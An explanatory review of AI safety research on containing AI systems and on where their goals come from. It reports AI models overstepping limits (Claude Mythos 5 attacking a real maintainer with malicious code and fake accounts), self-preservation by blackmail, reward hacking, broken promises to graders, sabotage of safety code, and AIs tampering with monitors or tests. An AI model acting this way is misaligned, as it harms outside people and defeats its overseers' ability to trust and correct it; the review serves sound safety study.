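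Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, agreed that isolation won't keep an advanced AI safe in the long run, but argued that researchers need it while they test one. An AI with an unsafe goal could have reason to falsify its test results, hide copies of itself in other hardware or tamper with the programs that monitor it. If it can do any of these things, researchers can't trust a good test result. Developers are also unlikely to get an AI's goals right on the first attempt, and isolation gives them a chance to find the mistake and try again.

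Unplugging the network cable protects computers elsewhere, but not the tests, the monitors or the machine that the AI runs on. Babcock and colleagues therefore also wanted barriers inside the container, to stop the AI from switching off its tripwires (monitors that shut it down if it behaves dangerously) or learning what they were.

Critical flaws had come to light within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product that researchers examined, so they recommended combining several dissimilar barriers. Screening the outputs can stop only the harm that the filter or human reviewer recognises. People working with a container may also be tempted to disable part of it if it makes research too awkward.

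### The boxed myopic agent

Containers normally work by stopping an AI from doing what it would otherwise do. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a container designed to remove the AI's reason to try. The AI inside, a boxed myopic agent called BoMAI, is a reinforcement learner based on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises its reward over a long future. If AIXI could take control of the source of its reward and keep people from taking it back, it would earn more reward than by doing any task they set. Cohen and colleagues therefore shortened the period over which BoMAI's reward counts and designed a room to match.

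The computer and a human operator are in this sealed room. BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these steps. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the computer records a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. BoMAI chooses its texts to maximise the total reward of the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

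Suppose the delivery firm puts its planner in such a room, and a dispatcher goes in each morning to get the day's routes. The dispatcher scores the routes, the episode ends, the door opens and the vans leave. If the routes empty the ring road, that happens after the episode's last reward, so it doesn't increase the planner's reward. In a causal influence diagram of the room, no path of arrows leads from the planner's outputs through the outside world to a reward from that episode. The planner therefore has no control incentive over anything outside the room.

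The routes still affect the traffic because the dispatcher carries them out of the room and acts on them, as with any oracle. The barrier only delays these effects until they are too late to change the reward. The planner also remains an agent, because it still searches for the outputs that will earn the most reward from the person in the room.

Under this arrangement, the dispatcher must reward the routes before anyone drives them, so the planner gains from routes that look good, even if they aren't. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive its operator, but they regard this as a recoverable mistake. When a solution fails, the operators understand the problem better, and in a later episode they can ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

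"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes blackmail seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the damage off. The paper answers that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can leave the room and do nothing. But it also says that the operator could serve BoMAI unknowingly, so this defence requires the operator to do something close to literally nothing.

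The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes two variants that should favour correct answers over convincing ones. In one, two agents share the room and argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. The other has no reward. The operator reads BoMAI's text and then states a probability for some event, and BoMAI chooses its text to maximise that probability's expected log likelihood score. It predicts events as though its own actions couldn't affect them, so it has no incentive to rig them.

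### What the theorem guarantees

The diagram describes the true situation, but BoMAI plans with a model of the world that it has to learn. The reward is also stored as a number in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. BoMAI might learn to model the reward as the number the operator typed, or as whatever the memory finally contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit BoMAI's past experience equally well. But the second model would give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

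Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use to make that model unlikely. Each of BoMAI's possible world-models is a program that has only ℓ memory cells for predicting an episode's observations and rewards, but unlimited memory between episodes. Before BoMAI has any data, it gives each program a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that needs ten more cells than an otherwise similar one starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight if β = 0.5, and a ten-billionth if β = 0.1.

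A program that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is closed doesn't have to track outside events until the episode ends. If a program makes the current reward depend on outside events, it has to track them during the episode, which should take more cells.

A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. By the Eventual Benignity theorem, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over some of its episodes, and that it calls on the mentor less and less.

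The proof assumes that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues also assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does (the Space Requirements Assumption).

The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared the smallest successful neural networks for ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer had 20 units for a task with 2 state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24. Tasks with more variables did not always need wider networks, since 8 units were enough for a task with 3. More importantly, the tasks are mostly unrelated, while the assumption concerns a single environment with and without an added part. Cohen and colleagues found no data on that case and presented their comparison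 only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

The guarantee is asymptotic because BoMAI rules out bad models by comparing their predictions with its experience, which takes time. Under the theorem's assumptions, there will probably be a last episode in which BoMAI plans with a dangerous model, but that episode could be the tenth or the ten-billionth. The theorem also doesn't give a value of β that is small enough.

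For the period before that episode, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends the reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it would learn this well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans there. That seems reasonable for an agent that starts learning from scratch, but a language model has read a great deal about the outside world before it is isolated.

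BoMAI could never run on a real computer, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. It also maximises the episode's reward by definition, whereas a trained network may have learned some other goal. If that goal concerned the outside world, the sealed door would only delay the network until the operator left with the answer.

### Can a program check other programs for harm?

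Another way to contain an AI would be to examine every program before it runs and block the harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no procedure can do this for all programs. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had proved that no general method can solve it.

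For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. Running *T* by itself harms nobody, so the new program does harm only if *T* stops. A checker that could always recognise a harmful program could therefore be used to determine whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*. No method can do that, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting only one password. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, because it could run any program on inputs as complicated as the state of the world.

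The proof is correct, but it relies on a demanding definition of containment. A control method must stop the machine from acting when it would do harm and allow it to act when it would not. A method that blocks every harmful program fails this test if it also blocks a few harmless ones, as does a method that blocks everything. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a planner with a cut cable, and it doesn't rule out a checker that lets a program run only if it comes with a proof that it is safe.

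This kind of checker reads a finite proof line by line and accepts or rejects it, so it never has to work out what an arbitrary program will do. It is easy to prove that a program stops if it counts down from ten. If a program stops only when it finds a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, there may be no proof that it stops, and without one the checker blocks the program. This rules out some harmless programs, but designers can often write a different program for the same job.

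Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They wrote that formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They thought a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

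This is a practical objection, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. The small operating-system kernel seL4 is written in C, a language that can express any program, yet it has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The busy beaver problem, one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples, also shows what proofs of particular cases can achieve. It concerns how many symbols a very simple machine can write before it stops, and no general method solves it. In 2016 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had managed to prove run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

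### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose putting checkers of this kind throughout the world's infrastructure. They rely on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Hardware would run code only after checking its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this rule to the chips that run AI, the factories that make those chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines, so that a harmful plan would face a check at every stage. Nobody would need to trust the AI that found the proofs, because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation.

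Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the final software to be a neural network, since the workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof. This would be an enormous step for a language model because, as they acknowledge, chatbots and translation systems outperform anything that people know how to program directly.

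In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro counted writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps. Proof has become much less of an obstacle now that AI can produce very large machine-checked proofs, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. It's fairly easy to formally specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and far harder to specify that an AI must not drive humanity extinct. They suggest starting with the easier kind of specification.

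Their plan also depends on almost everyone taking part, since a company could run unproved software on any powerful chip that doesn't require a proof. They compare their proposed rules to drug approval, with enforcement built into the hardware.

Proof can be useful even if nobody can verify the AI itself. The delivery firm could place a small program between its planner and the vans, with a proof that no command to exceed 40 km/h gets through. The proof would hold whatever the planner outputs and however intelligent it is. But it covers only the commands. Whether a van is safe at 40 km/h depends on brakes, roads and pedestrians, which the program does not model.

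### Guarantees about a modelled world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) includes this dependence in its definition of a guaranteed safe system. Such a system needs a world model that describes how its surroundings behave, a safety specification that defines what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or a comparable assurance such as a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

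Suppose the firm specifies that a van must always be able to stop within 20 metres. Its world model assumes a dry road, where the brakes engage after half a second and the van then loses 5 metres per second of speed every second. A van moving at *v* metres per second then needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop. At 40 km/h that is about 18 metres, so the verifier approves. On ice the van might lose only 1 metre per second of speed every second, and it would need about 67 metres. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't apply to icy roads.

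*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that world models, where feasible, cover more possibilities than will actually occur. If the firm's model assumes that any road may be icy, the highest speed the firm can prove safe falls by nearly half, to about 21 km/h. The firm is then protected against ice, but not against a danger that nobody thought to include in the model.

The chance that the model is wrong can easily exceed the accident risk stated in the guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. The firm can then conclude only that the chance of an accident is at most about 1 per cent. People are also harder to model than brakes, and a guarantee that an AI's advice will harm nobody would need a reliable model of how people respond to it.

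The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has been trying to make such guarantees practical since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on this had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

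ARIA also moved £18 million from adapting AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) had explained that AI was improving so quickly that many of the abilities it had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. One of the projects' aims is to contain AI agents.

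Proof has a good record on this narrower problem. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A verified container could therefore lack many of the software flaws that worried Babcock and colleagues, but people could still let the AI out.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is also interested in monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and raise an alarm when the two disagree. A van could detect ice this way if it brakes gently before it has to brake hard.

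If all this succeeds, AI systems may well act with more autonomy. Ammann hopes that verified guarantees will let AI work in areas that currently require a person to oversee every step. A firm with a proven speed limiter and a good model of its roads would have less reason to pay a dispatcher. The planner behind the limiter would still choose whichever permitted commands led to early deliveries, including those that empty the ring road at 40 km/h.

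## Where do an AI system's goals come from, and can training change them?

A speed limiter restricts what a delivery planner can do but doesn't change its preference for early deliveries. That preference came from training, and the planner's developers at least know what they rewarded. With a language model, developers often can't tell which goals it has learned, or whether it has anything that should be called a goal.

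*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "learned implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may be unable to detect from a system's outputs. The paper traces this behaviour to training systems to imitate people and to rewarding outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. Another possible source, which researchers described in 2019, is a search process that forms inside the network because it helps with the training task.

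### Imitation, reward and internal search

A language model that learns to continue people's writing also learns to imitate the pursuit of goals in that writing. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a model could acquire a drive for self-preservation this way. A goal learned by imitation may depend on the role the model is playing, since the same parameters can produce a letter from a blackmailer or from a nurse.

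Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the designers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it often ran past it. Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The reward may also contain a mistake. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to.

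Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for those that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that on some tasks the best settings may make the network run a search of its own, with its own measure of a good result. A chess network that memorised replies would need one for every position, whereas a network that looks ahead and rates the resulting positions can handle new ones. But training scores only the moves. If the network's internal rating agrees with the training score on every position in training and differs elsewhere, nothing in training would correct it. In the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues considered, a network with a different goal understands that it is in training and scores well to keep that goal.

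A model can also have regular tendencies without any of this. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, count "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motivation, and point out that having motivations doesn't imply a coherent long-term goal. When circumstances change, a system acting from habit behaves as it did before, while a system with a goal changes its behaviour to reach the same outcome. If the goal is stable, the system does this across many kinds of situation. The program that ran past the coin showed no sign of planning, and may have run right only out of habit.

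### Would a good imitator be safe?

In their 2025 paper *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who helped design the boxed agent BoMAI, argue that imitation is a fairly safe way to build a capable system. They reason that people's ordinary behaviour has not caused human extinction, so a system that does what a person would have done in its place should be about as unlikely to cause it. They also rebut six arguments to the contrary. Most of these describe a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behaviour to pursue its own goals, as in the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described. Cohen and Hutter consider these scenarios implausible.

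The argument depends on how accurate the imitation is. Suppose a person would cause a disaster with probability *p*, and the imitator's probability of any outcome differs from the person's by at most *δ*. The imitator then causes a disaster with probability at most *p* + *δ*. But training measures errors one word at a time, and they accumulate. If the imitator's average log likelihood is *ε* per word below the best possible, then after *n* words *δ* can be as large as √(*nε*/2). Even if *ε* is one millionth, far better than any real model achieves, *δ* can be as large as 22 per cent after 100,000 words.

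That is an upper limit, and most of an imitator's differences from human behaviour would be mistakes, which rarely amount to a workable plan for a disaster. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion may therefore hold even where the inequality guarantees little. It is harder to know what *p* should be, because no person has ever run as thousands of fast copies and because the model can be prompted to imitate someone dangerous.

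The training text also contains fictional AI characters. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company later attributed this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If that explanation is right, the model was imitating AI characters, and the good record of real people is weak evidence of how those characters behave.

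Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore strongest for a system that imitates ordinary people doing ordinary work and receives no other training. Most chatbots and agents today are also trained with reinforcement learning, which the argument doesn't cover.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model trained to predict the next word can still plan further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity while it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the second line before writing any of it. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and when they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

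This is planning, because the model had settled on an ending and the earlier words depended on it. But the plan covered only one line, and the search was small, with two candidate words visible. The researchers found representations of planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The experiment also doesn't show a stable goal, since the aim of ending on "rabbit" is gone once the line is finished.

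Not all models plan this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, on the same rhyming task and found that it improvised. On short programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one word to the next. Training it to follow instructions refined planning it already did, which suggests that learning to predict text can be enough to produce some planning.

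### Working for the grader

Experimenters moved the coin and discovered what the video game program had learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did something similar with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader (the automated process that scores answers in reinforcement learning) rewards, as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore gave models the false belief that the grader rewards something different from what users want.

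Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes in the style it believes its grader rewards, the researchers call the model reward-seeking. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them. The researchers had to mention the users because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users like the same style.

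The researchers applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices between any two of the others changed much less.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete its coding task without that tool. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse.

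| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finished tasks roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

This is better evidence of a goal than the program that ran to the right, because the late snapshot's behaviour changed when its beliefs about the reward changed. Kenton and colleagues' mouse passes their test for the same reason, since it switches sides when the cheese moves. The result doesn't show long-range planning, because most of the tasks were short and simple. It doesn't show a stable goal either. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and they can't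 tell from their method whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. This would matter once nobody was grading, because a model that sought approval only to protect another goal would have no reason to keep behaving well.

The model's written reasoning does not always settle the question. OpenAI reports that by the end of this kind of training, some of the reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. The reasoning can also be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

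Training models to cheat made them more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that trick. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* nevertheless describes the score-chasing of current models as "still somewhat incoherent".

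Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One null result on a different model doesn't overturn the finding about o3, but that finding comes from a single training run, and nobody has yet shown which features of the run produced it.

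### How a habit spreads through training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

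A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model sometimes uses a trick that works on only one kind of task. The odds of it using the trick rather than its ordinary way of working start at 1 to 100 and double with every 50 rounds of training on that kind of task. The model could also work out what the grader wants. The odds of that strategy against the ordinary way of working start at 1 to 10,000 and double every 100 rounds, on any kind of task. After 2,000 rounds on the kind of task where the trick works, the trick's odds have doubled 40 times and the grader strategy's 20 times, so the trick is about a hundred million times as common as the grader strategy.

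If the 2,000 rounds are spread over 50 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets 40 rounds, too few to double once, and stays below 2 per cent. The grader strategy still doubles 20 times and reaches odds of about 100 to 1. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it was at the start.

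The developers of a model called Beam tested a similar equation on real training runs (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Their equation, which borrows from population genetics, predicts how common a behaviour will become from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much better it scores than the alternatives. After they fitted one constant on a single run, the predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. They could also predict, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, whether a given reward would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour.

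These equations apply equally well to a preference for double quotation marks and to an evolving population of bacteria, so they are not evidence of planning or goals. But developers could use them to find out that a reward favours a harmful habit while the habit is still rare.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A small amount of training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for. On a selected set of these questions, the original model almost never gave harmful or hostile answers, but the fine-tuned model did so about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.

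The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the effect probably depended on what the answers implied about whoever wrote them. An assistant that gives users insecure code without telling them resembles the villains in the model's original training text, and fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to write as one of them.

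*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect after reinforcement learning at Anthropic. A model learned to cheat on the company's real coding tasks and then misbehaved in other situations. When researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other situations.

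Neither experiment shows a stable goal. The model that Betley and colleagues trained still answered most questions normally, and its hostile answers were not directed at any particular outcome. Sabotaging code without getting caught takes some planning, but a model that does so in one case out of eight is not pursuing sabotage consistently. A broad change of character can still do harm and may be hard to detect. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, so a model may pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when something in the context resembles its bad training.

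### One scenario and five Claude models

If training determines what a model tends to pursue, models with different training should behave differently even when they have the same tools and the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, could make this comparison after an accident in July 2026, when it was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned target, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

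Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

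After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it pointed to the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack.

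Mythos 5 planned, since it worked through many steps and looked for ways around obstacles. It also kept working towards the same result as the facts changed, which is a sign that it had a goal. But that goal was to finish the task the testers had set, and nothing in the replays suggests that the goal would outlast the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the bias in the model's reasoning probably came from a drive to complete assigned tasks, though they had only indirect evidence.

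They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. In each, the model had an assigned target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Claude model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
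| Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The scenarios and simulated tools were the same for each model, so the wide differences must come from the models. But not all of these differences reflect what the models were disposed to do. When Opus 4.8 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more able model with the same disposition might have attacked more often. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task.

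The newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Some models may have held back because they expected a grader to check, as the late snapshot of o3 did when it kept its promise.

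### Can training give a model better goals?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from blackmailing people in a test by training them on similar cases. The models' test scores improved, but their behaviour in separate audits did not.

Other kinds of training carried over much better. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though in the test the AI itself faces the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Advice and explanations probably carried over better than examples of the test because they teach reasons that apply elsewhere, rather than a response to one test.

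Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for this explanation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. As with the coin, the examples fitted more than one value, and two models fine-tuned on identical examples could learn different values depending on which specification their earlier documents discussed.

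Reinforcement learning can also teach good behaviour. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved a model's behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. The training worked on GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 steps, but had much weaker results on other models. They suspect their data was not good enough for those models, or newer models had less room to improve.

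Removing bad examples from training data is less reliable than adding good ones. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, its teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both behaviours largely to the model's teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not. The original teacher's other answers evidently still passed the behaviours on, although nobody knows which features of those answers were responsible.

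Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful in December 2026. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious training did not carry over. Their successes show that broader change is possible, at least on older models and in fictional dilemmas, but the team's assessment suggests that developers can't yet count on it.

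Even a broad improvement may not last if developers later train the model for other abilities. Anthropic had AI agents design alignment training for its models and reported promising results, but it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In the o3 run, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training aimed at capability, which is a reason to test this.

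Højmark and colleagues also suspect that alignment training will work less well on a model that already seeks reward. If such a model learns that graders now reward honesty, it will be honest wherever it expects a grader, and its scores will look the same as those of a model that has come to value honesty. Their method could help developers tell the two apart. After alignment training, developers could give the model documents saying that its grader rewards broken promises, and see whether it still keeps its promises.

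## Can training produce a capable system with no goals of its own?

Telling a model that its grader rewards broken promises might reveal a goal that training has already produced. LawZero wants to keep such goals from forming. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts today's assistants, which developers train to please people, with a proposed Scientist AI, which would learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true. The effects of its answers would play no part in its training.

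Bengio's team proposed the Scientist AI in 2025 and followed it with a formal safety case in July 2026. LawZero is still building the system, so the case for its safety consists mostly of arguments about the design.

### Averaging over theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system with a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory's weight is its prior multiplied by its likelihood. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories have higher priors. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The system's answer should be the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Statisticians call the resulting probabilities the Bayesian posterior.

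Suppose two equally simple theories explain a delivery firm's records equally well, but the first implies that a new brake fluid is harmless and the second that it corrodes the brakes within a year. Ordinary training could produce a system that relies on either theory, and one that relied on the first would call the fluid safe. Averaging the two theories' predictions gives a 50 per cent chance of corrosion, which is enough reason not to use the fluid.

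The system could also suggest experiments for people to carry out, ranked by how much each should reduce the uncertainty between theories. If the corrosion theory gives a 0.9 probability of rust in the pipes after three months and the other theory gives 0.1, inspecting the pipes yields 0.53 bits of information on average. A test with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 yields only 0.03 bits. Because this ranking selects actions for their results, the 2025 proposal warns against experiments that tamper with the source of the information.

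The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, which is meant to stop it from carrying a plan from one answer to the next. But a question that includes a long history could give it the information it needs to continue a plan. Similarly, a chess program can discard everything after each move and still win, because the board contains all the information it needs.

### "X is true" and "someone wrote X"

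A model that learns to continue people's writing also learns the goals and falsehoods in it. LawZero proposes to address this with contextualisation, which rewrites the training data to attribute each claim to its source. If a mechanic's report says that van 7's brakes are sound, the dataset records that the mechanic wrote this on a particular date, which is true even if the brakes are faulty. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements appear as plain facts.

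The system treats the true condition of the brakes as a latent variable, which it has to infer because nobody observed it directly. Suppose half of such old vans have sound brakes. The mechanic earns a fee for every van that passes, and so writes "sound" for 99 per cent of good brakes and 90 per cent of bad ones. A model that imitates the mechanic will write "sound" 94.5 per cent of the time. But the mechanic's report of "sound" raises the probability that the brakes are sound only from 50 to about 52 per cent. If someone then measures a long stopping distance, which happens with 5 per cent of sound brakes and 80 per cent of bad ones, that probability falls to about 6 per cent.

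Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, describes this as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" The change also helps protect the system from being misled by repeated claims. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that filling the internet with claims that the Earth is flat would teach a contextualised system more about the people making them, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

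Most human writing contains claims rather than measurements, so training might rarely involve estimating plain facts. Bengio and colleagues' safety case therefore requires training to include "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone asserts X. The system must then give X a probability that also fits the rest of the data.

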